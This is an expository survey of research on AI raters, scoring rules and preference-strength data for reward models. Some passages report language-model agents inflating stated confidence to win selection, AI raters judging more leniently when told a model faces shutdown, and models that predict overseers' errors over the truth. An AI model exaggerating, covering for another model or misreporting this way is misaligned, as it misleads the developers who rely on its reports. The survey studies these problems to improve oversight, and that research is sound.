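Developers who combine several AI raters usually keep the most accurate ones and drop the rest. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, finds that the full panel gives better probabilities once developers have used labelled pairs to estimate how much to trust each rater. A rater that is right 70% of the time adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log-odds of the answer it picks, and one that is right only 30% of the time subtracts 0.85, so their votes are equally informative.

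Li tested a panel of 174 reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. After the same calibration step, the full panel typically gave the correct answer a probability of 99.4%, compared with 98.7% for a panel of the five most accurate members. Without that step, dropping weak members sometimes gave better results.

Calibrating a panel of AI raters takes human labels, and more flexible methods need more of them. Seven raters choosing between two answers can produce 128 patterns of votes, and seven raters giving five-point scores can produce 78,125, so a table with a separate prediction for each pattern will have many empty cells. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler methods of combining seven raters. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was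 statistically clear in 11.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) instead trains a separate model to predict, for each item, whether a particular AI rater's score will be close to a human expert's, so it too estimates the chance that a rater is right. To calibrate the size of a preference, developers would need human labels that measure size, such as choices between gambles. The datasets in these studies lack such labels and contain only simple choices and marks.

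### A cap set by the designer

An early use of AI raters deliberately discarded strength. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers, and used its probabilities as labels for training a reward model. When the model reasoned before choosing, its reasoning usually settled on one answer, so the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than limiting them to between 20% and 80%.

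The designer capped the raters' probabilities at 60%, so a 61% preference and a 99.9% preference both became 60%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41, while 99% corresponds to 4.6. The cap made sense because the extreme probabilities were overconfident, but with it, nearly all the labels from this kind of rater recorded which option the rater preferred and the same small strength.

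### What would an incentive be for a model?

Giving a model an incentive can mean very different things.

A developer can use the prompt to promise an AI rater a reward, such as points for accurate confidence. The model never receives anything it could use, so the promise works only if the model behaves like a person trying to earn points.

A developer can also use the reward in training, where the algorithm adjusts the model to make reports with high rewards more likely. The developer doesn't need to promise the model a reward, and training works even if the model has no notion of one.

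Finally, a model may have its own aims for what its ratings lead to, like the labeller who cares how the finished model turns out. For instance, it might rate another model leniently to save it from being shut down.

### Rewards promised in the prompt

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promised rewards on groups of six language-model agents. Each agent offered material for a web search and stated how confident it was that the material was relevant. A coordinator selected the two agents that stated the highest confidence. The researchers recorded each agent's stated confidence before announcing any payoffs, then asked again under different rules.

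When the prompt promised a benefit for being selected, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a Brier score, which rewards accurate confidence, reduced the increase to 0.070.

A proper scoring rule can't completely remove the exaggeration, because the fixed benefit of being selected can exceed the penalty for overstating confidence. Under the Brier score, overstating confidence by d adds d² to the expected penalty. If the benefit of selection is 0.1, an agent gains from any overstatement below about 0.32 that gets it selected, such as claiming 90% confidence when it is 60% confident.

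Zhou and colleagues therefore tested two rules that cancel the benefit of selection. Compensated scoring subtracts the benefit from the agent's payoff and adds the Brier score. Audited pivot scoring also credits agents for relevant material and deducts the value of what they displace, as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments do. In these tests, the agents had a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report.

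| Promised payoff | Tool | Average distance from first stated confidence | Agents that crossed the selection cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection benefit | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensated scoring | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

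The tool made reports more accurate only when the rule rewarded accuracy. When the selection benefit wasn't cancelled, the tool seems to have helped the agents find profitable exaggerations. The near-perfect results at the bottom of the table therefore show that models can follow a list of payoffs, but not that they would work out the honest report by themselves. Even with no payoff, the agents' second answers differed from their first by 0.185 on average, so much of the error wasn't strategic.

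Checking every outcome would be expensive, so the rules allow the organiser to audit a random sample. If the organiser checks a tenth of the outcomes, it multiplies the audited part of the payoff by ten. This keeps the average incentive the same but makes the payoffs vary more. In two test settings, their variance was 15 and 30 times as high as with full checking.

The organiser also has to know how much the agents gain from being selected. When Zhou and colleagues set the assumed benefit off by 5%, audited pivot scoring reproduced the right selection only 46.5% of the time, and compensated scoring about 15%.

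*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses a similar conflict, in which a model's reported confidence affects both its score and whether a developer approves its action. Abstention could create the same problem for an AI rater. If training rewarded the rater each time its judgment passed the cut-off, it would tend to become overconfident.

Audits work here because someone can check whether the material was relevant, which isn't possible for a preference strength. The developer could check which answer people prefer, but that again rewards accurate probabilities.

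### Rewards used in training

A reward in training can avoid the problem of an agent miscalculating its best report, because the algorithm finds high-reward behaviour by trial and error. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models to answer questions and state their confidence. The reward was

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. This combines a point for being right with a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence.

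Suppose an AI rater has to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the evidence implies a 70% chance that they prefer A. If the rater picks A and reports 0.7, its average reward is 0.49. Reporting 1 lowers this to 0.40, and picking B and honestly reporting 0.3 lowers it to 0.09. In general, the average reward for an honest report is p², where p is the chance that the rater's pick is right. The rater therefore does best by picking the more likely answer and reporting its true confidence.

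The researchers prove that other bounded proper scoring rules can also reward both accuracy and calibration. The logarithmic score can fail because it has no lower bound. On an open question, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. In their experiments, training with the Brier score substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

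The same approach could train a rater to report strengths. If the penalty is the squared distance from a human strength rating, the best report is the average rating that people would give. But the trained rater copies any distortion in the human ratings, including the capping of strong preferences at the end of the scale.

Peer prediction can provide a training reward without human labels. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), several models answer the same question. A separate, often much smaller model calculates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another model's answer. The reward for that other answer is the increase in log-probability. For example, if reading it raises the probability from 1% to 4%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

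To test peer-prediction scores as a training signal, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter AI rater worked less well.

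Peer prediction also did better than direct judgment at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the answering models were much larger than the scoring model. AI raters judging directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold size difference. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scoring model has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer makes its predictions worse and earns a lower score.

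These results have limits. In one test with four answering models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the models were deceptive. A smaller scoring model was less affected. The scores also tracked accuracy much more closely in science and mathematics (a correlation of 0.66 across subjects) than in other subjects (0.33), and they barely tracked it in the humanities (0.02).

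That is a poor sign for preference ratings, because judging which of two poems is better is closer to the humanities than to mathematics. The experiments also score whole answers and don't test whether peer prediction can get an AI rater to report that one answer is much better than another, not just slightly better.

### When the rating affects another model

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair et al., 2026) tested whether AI raters change their verdicts when they are told the consequences. Three AI raters marked 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In some runs, an added sentence in the instructions said that low scores would lead to the rated model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

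The raters mostly became more lenient, especially towards subtly harmful answers. In the largest shift, the share of these answers that DeepSeek-R1 marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Overall, 58 of 72 comparisons showed either leniency or no change. This count somewhat overstates the pattern because it includes refusals that a rater had never marked unsafe and so couldn't treat more leniently.

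Gupta and colleagues suspect that the raters were lenient because training has given them a general tendency to avoid conflict. An attempt to protect the other model seems less likely, because the largest shift came in the runs that mentioned release to millions of users, where a rater concerned about the consequences should have been stricter. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgments found no mention of the consequences.

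If that explanation is right, a strategyproof rule wouldn't help, because the raters aren't choosing their reports to get a better outcome. Leaving the consequences out of the instructions is a more practical remedy.

### Training shapes aims, but mechanism design takes them as given

The theory of truthful scoring assumes a person who already wants something. For example, an auction can reveal what a painting is worth to a bidder because the bidder wants the painting and the winner gets it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training instead shapes what a model aims for, and that developers need the model to stay honest after training, when an honest answer no longer brings a reward.

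They prove that training can't guarantee this if it scores models only on their behaviour and nothing else favours one capable model over another. Suppose engineers train a model to classify code as correct or incorrect, and label every training example correctly. One possible model reports whether it believes the code works. Another predicts what the engineers would say. Both get perfect scores, so training may produce either. They give different answers only after training, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineers to find.

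The result is worse if the engineers make systematic mistakes, because a fully capable model then earns the highest reward by predicting their verdicts, including the mistakes.

Developers often want an AI rater of preferences to predict what people would say. This becomes a problem when people misjudge an answer. A reader might rate dangerous medical advice at 0.9 because it sounds confident, but would rate it at 0 after learning what it does. An AI rater that learned to predict people's first reactions would report 0.9, even if it could work out that the advice was dangerous.

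One reply is that scoring rules matter in training because they shape the model. If exaggeration earns a higher reward, training will tend to produce a rater that exaggerates. Qiu and colleagues use this argument for peer prediction, where honest answering is an equilibrium that training can reach. A truthful scoring rule removes one way that training can make a rater dishonest, but Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that it can't ensure honesty on new kinds of question.

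Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer another reply. They treat the finished model as an agent whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know, and look for rules that work for many possible preferences. They describe three ways to understand a model's "preferences":

- Literally, they are whatever training has reinforced.
- Metaphorically, they are a compact description of consistent choices, with no claim about what happens inside the model.
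- Normatively, they are a standard that capable models should come to meet, since inconsistent choices would let others exploit them in markets.

The metaphorical reading assumes the least about the model, but it still requires the model's choices to be consistent. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that larger models choose more consistently, and accept that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt. A rater that gives its most common score only half the time is a poor fit for this kind of theory.

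Their approach has one advantage over paying people because rewards for a model need not cost money, so a developer can multiply a weak incentive by a thousand without exceeding a budget. This advantage is smaller when the training algorithm rescales rewards to a standard range, as some common ones do.

The designer can also use rewards to cancel a known bias. Suppose an AI rater behaves as if its target were 0.2 above the true strength and it lost the square of its report's distance from that target. For a true strength of 0.7, it reports 0.9. If the designer subtracts 0.4 times the report from the rater's reward, the best report becomes 0.7. The same correction works for every true strength between 0 and 1.

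The designer usually doesn't know the bias, so Bergemann and colleagues let a weaker model observe it and choose the correction. The weaker model may have a bias too, and could misstate the stronger model's bias to get the result it prefers. To prevent this, the designer attaches high rewards to two extreme actions. If the weaker model chooses the wrong correction, the stronger one will sometimes take an extreme action, and the weaker model then loses more than it could gain from the misstatement.

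The proof requires these actions to lie well outside the normal range. If that range is 0 to 1 and the weaker model's bias is at most 0.1, the actions must lie above about 1.56 and below about −0.56. A rating scale from 0 to 1 doesn't include such values, so a designer would have to add them.

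## Does strength data make better reward models?

Training a language model involves trade-offs, because a change that improves its answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 pairs of answers while they trained a model on ordinary choices between two answers. The model learned to favour the preferred answers overall, but it fitted 27% of the pairs worse after training than before. Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how much each pair matters, which ordinary choices don't record.

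### What choices alone can cost

In Whitfill and Slocum's proof from the first section, two developers give identical labels but want different models, so no method that uses only those labels can give both developers the model they want. More labels don't help, because the developers would agree on those too. Picking a model at random doesn't help either, since each would rather have their favourite for certain.

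In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) calculate how much a developer can lose this way, which the proof doesn't show. They treat a model as a collection of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step. Training only determines which strategy the model uses for which prompts, and the model often can't tell in advance what a prompt needs. The values below are adapted from one of their examples, in which the model must use the same strategy for all three prompts.

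| Strategy | Easy prompt 1 | Easy prompt 2 | Hard prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Check once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Check everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking once has the highest total, although it doesn't give the best answer to any prompt. It wins three of its six comparisons, while answering directly wins four. Ordinary reward learning ranks options by the share of comparisons they win, so it would teach the model to answer directly.

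Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that learning only from choices can produce a worse model than training could have produced, even with unlimited, error-free data. This holds for any type of model and any method that learns only from choices. If there are m strategies and far more prompts than the model can tell apart, the best model that training could have produced may be better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m.

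They also looked for the problem in practice. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one of which went back over its own steps, and asked the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro which was better. In a large majority of cases, it preferred the answer without the checking. This preference is sensible when both answers are right, but training a model on it discourages checking, which the model needs on harder questions.

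### Why choice frequencies don't fill the gap

Choice frequencies can't reliably supply the missing strengths, since a spelling slip and a dangerous medical error can both lose nearly every comparison. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi add that developers would need to know exactly how raters' errors depend on strength, which is hard to check. The usual formula depends on the difference between two rewards. Another version of the Bradley–Terry model depends on their ratio:

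P(A preferred to B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)).

If raters follow this version, they choose the higher-valued option 67% of the time whether the values are 1 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. The difference in the first pair is 50 times as large as in the second, but no number of repeated choices would show this. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that the worst-case loss is even greater under this version and grows at least in proportion to m.

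One voting rule from the literature always comes within a constant factor of the best possible total preference strength while asking for only a few exact strengths. The number it asks for grows with the square of the logarithm of m, the number of options. A developer might therefore need strength ratings for only a small part of the data, provided those ratings are accurate.

### 25,000 hypothetical payments

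To collect preference strengths for their CardinalPrefs dataset, Whitfill and Slocum showed labellers a prompt with two answers. Labellers ranked the answers and wrote down the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. In some cases, they gave the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Five labellers judged over 25,000 pairs and reported that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing.

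The amounts look sensible. One labeller gave a value of 6.34 to replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a real answer about data structures. A choice between two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family" got 0.13.

Training minimises (Δ − w)², where w is the stated amount and Δ is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this leads to the best available model if the data cover every pair, the amounts are accurate, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater.

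In their main experiments, Whitfill and Slocum use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of training a separate reward model on the amounts. DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons and treats changes in an answer's probability as its reward. The experiments compare ordinary DPO, which uses only choices, with a version that fits the stated amounts.

In one experiment, labellers judged two models that differed on three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on the choices.

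The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The amounts were right in 44 of these and the choices in 16, with both counted as right when the labeller liked the two models equally. The advantage is therefore a net 28 cases. It is statistically clear, but Whitfill and Slocum piloted several set-ups and expanded the one with promising results, which makes a favourable result more likely. The same labeller also gave both the amounts and the overall verdict, and could have reached the verdict by adding up the amounts.

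A second experiment replaced the labellers with a reward model, whose scores served as the true strengths. Training on the exact gaps between scores gave a 50% higher average reward than training on choices, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The advantage was largest for pairs with large gaps. This is a good estimate of how much perfect strength data could help, but human ratings are much noisier.

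The final experiment used the labellers' real amounts to train a chatbot.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

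The model trained on amounts got no more pairs right overall, but it did better on the important ones and worse on style, as the theory predicts. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, was 55% higher, but both rates are very low, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error. The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

The results also depend heavily on β, which here controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on choices. At 0.25, both models favoured it only 34% of the time. Changing β affected the results much more than changing the data did, although training on amounts never did worse overall than training on choices.

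Whitfill and Slocum also report that a model trained on amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained with DPO. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the DPO model wasn't trained on the amounts and its rewards are in different units. If the real gaps are 1 and 3 and a model predicts 2 and 6, the proportions are right but the squared errors are 1 and 9. The researchers rescaled the amounts to match the spread of Bradley–Terry rewards, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Correlating predicted amounts with stated ones would have been a better test.

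### Were the stated amounts truthful?

Labellers did not pay the amounts they wrote down, so they could write $5 or $50 at no cost, and the ratings were not incentive-compatible. The random-price procedure would have given them a reason to answer honestly, but only if they actually had to pay and received the better answer.

The labellers earned about $15 an hour, plus a bonus for accuracy, which Whitfill and Slocum measured by agreement. The bonus encourages labellers to be careful, but also to write what others would write. On a small set of shared examples, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

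Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical payments by citing a 2005 review of economic experiments, which they read as showing that real and hypothetical payments don't produce very different answers. They also divide each labeller's amounts by their spread, so exaggerating every amount by the same factor has no effect on training. Uneven exaggeration is still harmful, such as when a labeller triples the amounts only for safety problems because that seems like the responsible thing to write.

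### Where strength enters the loss

Most strength data come from marks such as "slightly better" and "much better", not from payments. Developers can use these marks in several ways when fitting a reward model. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Let m be the recorded strength.

- **Margin:** −log σ(Δ − m). Meta used this for its Llama 2 models in 2023. According to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, it tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four marks from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". A strong preference needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss.
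- **Weighting:** −m log σ(Δ). A pair with a strength of 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair with a strength of 1.
- **Soft labels:** −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ). The developer turns each mark into a probability p, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 75% for "slightly better".
- **Regression:** (Δ − m)², as in Whitfill and Slocum's method.

The name of a loss can be misleading. For example, the "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) is a weighted loss, because it multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10.

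These losses do quite different things to the reward gaps. Suppose 99% of raters prefer the clean spelling and call it slightly better (1), and 99% prefer the accurate medical answer and call it much better (3). The other 1% choose the opposite answer with the same strength. A reward model that can fit each pair separately would learn these gaps:

| Loss | Spelling slip | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
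| Ordinary | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Margin | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Weighted | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Soft labels (75% and 95%) | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Regression | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Only regression keeps the reported proportions. The margin adds a fixed amount to each gap, so the medical gap is only about a third larger than the spelling gap. The weighted loss gives both pairs the same gap because a weight applied to every rater's label cancels out.

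Weighting still helps when the reward model can't fit every pair, because it makes training prioritize strong preferences. It may also widen the reward gaps for those pairs. Real datasets often have one label per pair, so the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and training stops before the gap settles. Until then, a weight of 3 triples the gradient that widens the gap.

### Matched tests of the losses

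*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared several losses for training reward models, using the same prompts and answers for each. Annotators rated each answer for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, then compared the two answers to each prompt on a six-point scale, from "answer 1 is much better" to "answer 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter models and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

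| Training | From scratch | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | – |
| Ordinary choices | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weighted | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The weighted loss gained 1.2 points over ordinary choices, while the margin gave no improvement when training started from scratch. Regression on separate ratings did as well as the best loss for comparisons, and combining the two did better than either. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in it.

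The advantage almost disappeared in the finished chatbots. Those trained with DPO versions of the three comparison losses scored 52.8 (ordinary), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (weighted) on Arena-Hard, with margins of error of about 3 points. All three scored below the starting model's 55.7, although they improved on two other benchmarks.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared more losses in 2026 and proposed a new one. It divides the range of possible reward gaps into bands, one for each mark, and learns the boundaries from the data during training. If t is the boundary above a mark and Δ is the pair's reward gap, the chance that a rater gives that mark or a lower one is σ(t − Δ). For example, if "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 3 and "much better" covers everything above 3, a pair with a gap of 2 has a 35% chance of being marked "better" and a 27% chance of being marked "much better".

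They trained three small language models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on each of two datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a similar benchmark. The averages below cover all six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best result (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weighted | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
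| Learned boundaries | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |

A variant of the learned boundaries took the remaining first place. The new loss does best on average, but no loss is best everywhere, and the relative ranking of the margin and weighted losses reverses between the two benchmarks. The main comparison also omits the ordinary loss, so it can't show how much strength data helps.

In a separate test with one model, training with the ordinary loss left 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly ranked, against 282 with learned boundaries. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 87% smaller with learned boundaries, at 0.50 rather than 3.83. Some of that difference may reflect smaller rewards overall. They prove that multiplying all of a model's rewards and boundaries by the same factor can often lower its loss, and they add a penalty that prevents this for the learned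 boundaries. To compare how serious the errors are, one would first have to divide each model's gaps on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap.

### Do the benchmarks test strength at all?

RewardBench and RM-Bench test only whether a reward model gives the better answer a higher score, so a model could get 100% even if the size of every gap between its scores was wrong. Strength data can improve results on these benchmarks simply by showing which labels are trustworthy, since raters probably make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better.

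In one test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one mark, as if raters had misjudged strength throughout. The average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They present this as robustness to noise, but it also suggests that RewardBench is a poor test of whether strengths are calibrated.

They tested strength more directly by measuring how well the reward models predicted the marks on 448 new pairs. With learned boundaries, the prediction was within one mark of the label 72.5% of the time. They fitted boundaries afterwards to the models trained with the older losses, and the best of these reached 48.7%. This is evidence that models trained with the new loss learn more about the marks. But the boundaries depend on how reliably raters tell the marks apart, so the boundaries don't show that "much better" is worth three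 times as much as "slightly better".

### Ranking the comparisons

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) needs only a signal that ranks comparisons by preference strength, so it doesn't have to assign a number to each mark. One such signal is response time, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong. Because some raters are faster than others, the method compares times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one rater.

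Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. If the predicted gaps in that order are Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δₖ, the model gives the order a probability equal to the product, over every position j, of

e^Δⱼ / (e^Δⱼ + … + e^Δₖ + 1).

Training maximises this probability. Suppose a rater rejects the dangerous answer in 1.2 seconds and the misspelled one in 2.3. Reward gaps of 1.7 for the dangerous answer and 0.5 for the misspelled one give this order a probability of 42%, while swapping the gaps lowers it to 17%. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so developers can mix pairs with and without a strength signal.

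Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters, whose real utilities they knew. They measured the correlation between the predicted and real sizes of the utility gaps, ignoring direction, a kind of test that RewardBench lacks.

| Simulated raters | Ordinary choices | *ResponseRank* | Regression on response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Random noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
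| Psychological model of decisions | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Regression did badly because the simulated raters worked at different speeds. When they all worked at the same speed, regression matched or beat *ResponseRank* in two of the three settings. Regression is therefore a good choice only when a strength of 3 means the same thing throughout the data.

The results with real raters were mixed. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset of language model answers with four judgments per pair, and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2. Ranking pairs by how many raters agreed improved the score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary choices, and matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the raters' own marks, "slight" or "clear", added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Ranking by response time performed poorly, perhaps because raters also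 had to answer other questions about each pair.

Agreement is a choice frequency, which Whitfill and Slocum consider a poor measure of importance. Its success here doesn't refute them, because RewardBench 2 also rewards getting the order right, and agreement is a good guide to which labels are reliable. But in this test, asking several people which answer they preferred helped more than asking each person how strongly they preferred it, so there is reason to be cautious about expecting a strength question to improve a reward model's accuracy.

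### Are people better at comparing than scoring?

Critics of strength data argue that people can say which of two things is better but struggle to put a number on it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this with 15 art experts and 150 Chinese paintings. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities.

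The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, comparisons scored 0.795 and ratings 0.697. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of quality and type of painting. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, which could have favoured comparisons by averaging out mistakes, but the researchers report that the advantage remained with equal numbers of judgments.

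The researchers turned the comparisons into scores with two different formulas. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points, because comparisons alone left the scale undefined. Without those fixed points, the average disagreement between the formulas rose from 0.16 to 0.28 on the five-point scale. The ratings were less consistent than the comparisons, but they supplied the information about scale that the comparisons lacked.

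*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that comparisons were quicker and more consistent than direct ratings when people judged how well captions described images, though it had only eight participants. Neither study used language model answers, but Wang and colleagues did and found a related pattern. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

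According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), AI raters that compare answers can give too much weight to small differences in tone or style, which they might ignore if they scored each answer separately. Their preferences can also be circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Much of this evidence concerns whether raters should see one answer at a time or two, which is a separate question from whether they should report strength. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers had the benefit of a direct comparison because they saw both answers before saying how much better one was.

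Reporting strength is still hard. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on direction and strength together, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and removed pairs with large disagreements. Selecting similar judgments is bound to increase agreement, so 0.49 is the better measure of what raters can do.

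### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare incentivised with unincentivised strength ratings in reward-model training. Whitfill and Slocum used only hypothetical payments, and the tests of different losses used ratings from people who had no incentive to report strength truthfully. The existing experiments suggest that strength data can help, but they don't show whether a rule that rewards truthful ratings would make the data more useful.

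A developer could run the experiment with people who need the answers for their own work. Everyone would rate the same kinds of answers on the same scale, but only half would receive an answer drawn by a responsive lottery based on their ratings. The developer would then train a separate reward model on each half's ratings, with the same loss and the same number of pairs.

To judge the result, the developer would need to offer new raters real trade-offs, such as a large improvement on one prompt against small improvements on two others, and check which reward model predicts their choices better. A benchmark of right and wrong orderings would not be enough on its own.

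## What strength information is lost between the rater and the reward model?

Even if a rater sincerely reports exact preference strengths, the reward model can learn the wrong ones. Developers rescale the ratings, round them, combine them across raters and fit a model to the result, and any of these steps can change how strong a preference appears.

The table applies each step separately to the medical and spelling answers. For the rater in that example, the dangerous answer is 1 unit worse than the accurate one, the vague answer is 0.3 units worse, and the spelling slip makes an answer 0.01 units worse.

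| Step | Accurate over dangerous | Accurate over vague | Clean over slip | Can the developer repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true strengths) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | – |
| Worst answer is 0 and best is 1 in each prompt | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | Only with a new question |
| Five levels | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | Partly, with many ratings |
| Scale that ends at the vague answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 | Partly, with assumptions |
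| Rater skips the vague answer, developer enters 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | Only if a record of the blank remains |
| A different person rates the medical prompt and uses a fifth of the scale | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Partly, with shared examples |
| Bradley–Terry fit to choices that go one way 99% of the time | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | Only with strength data |

Rescaling each prompt does the most damage to the ratings. It makes the spelling slip count 100 times as much as it should, whereas a five-level scale only drops a preference that hardly matters. Suppose training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(4.6r), where r is its reward. The slip's true strength of 0.01 would raise the odds of the correctly spelled answer by 5%, but rescaling that strength to 1 raises them a hundredfold, the same increase that the accurate medical answer gets over the dangerous one.

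### When each prompt has its own 0 and 1

This happens even when no rater exaggerates. A sincere rater who follows the instruction "give the best answer 1 and the worst 0" will report 1 and 0 for the two spellings. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because every sincere rater who prefers the clean spelling will report the same pair of numbers.

The ratings preserve the proportions within each prompt, so only one scaling factor per prompt is missing. A developer could find it by asking the rater what risk of the dangerous answer they would accept to remove the spelling mistake. If the rater says 1%, the developer multiplies all the ratings for the spelling prompt by 0.01. But this requires a new judgment comparing the two prompts, which the original ratings don't provide.

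A responsive lottery over the answers to one prompt has the same blind spot. A rule of this kind turns a report into chances p₁, p₂ and so on of receiving each answer. The rater chooses the report that maximises

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …,

where the u's are the values of the answers. If another rater's values are a times as large plus b, with a above 0, their total is a(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …) + b, because the chances add up to 1. The same report maximises both totals. The rule therefore can't distinguish someone who would be horrified by the dangerous answer from someone who would be mildly annoyed.

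A truthful lottery over only two answers can't show how strongly a rater prefers one to the other. All raters who prefer the clean spelling have the same best report, however much they care. Much RLHF data consists of such pairs, and for these the lottery would reveal no more than an ordinary choice does.

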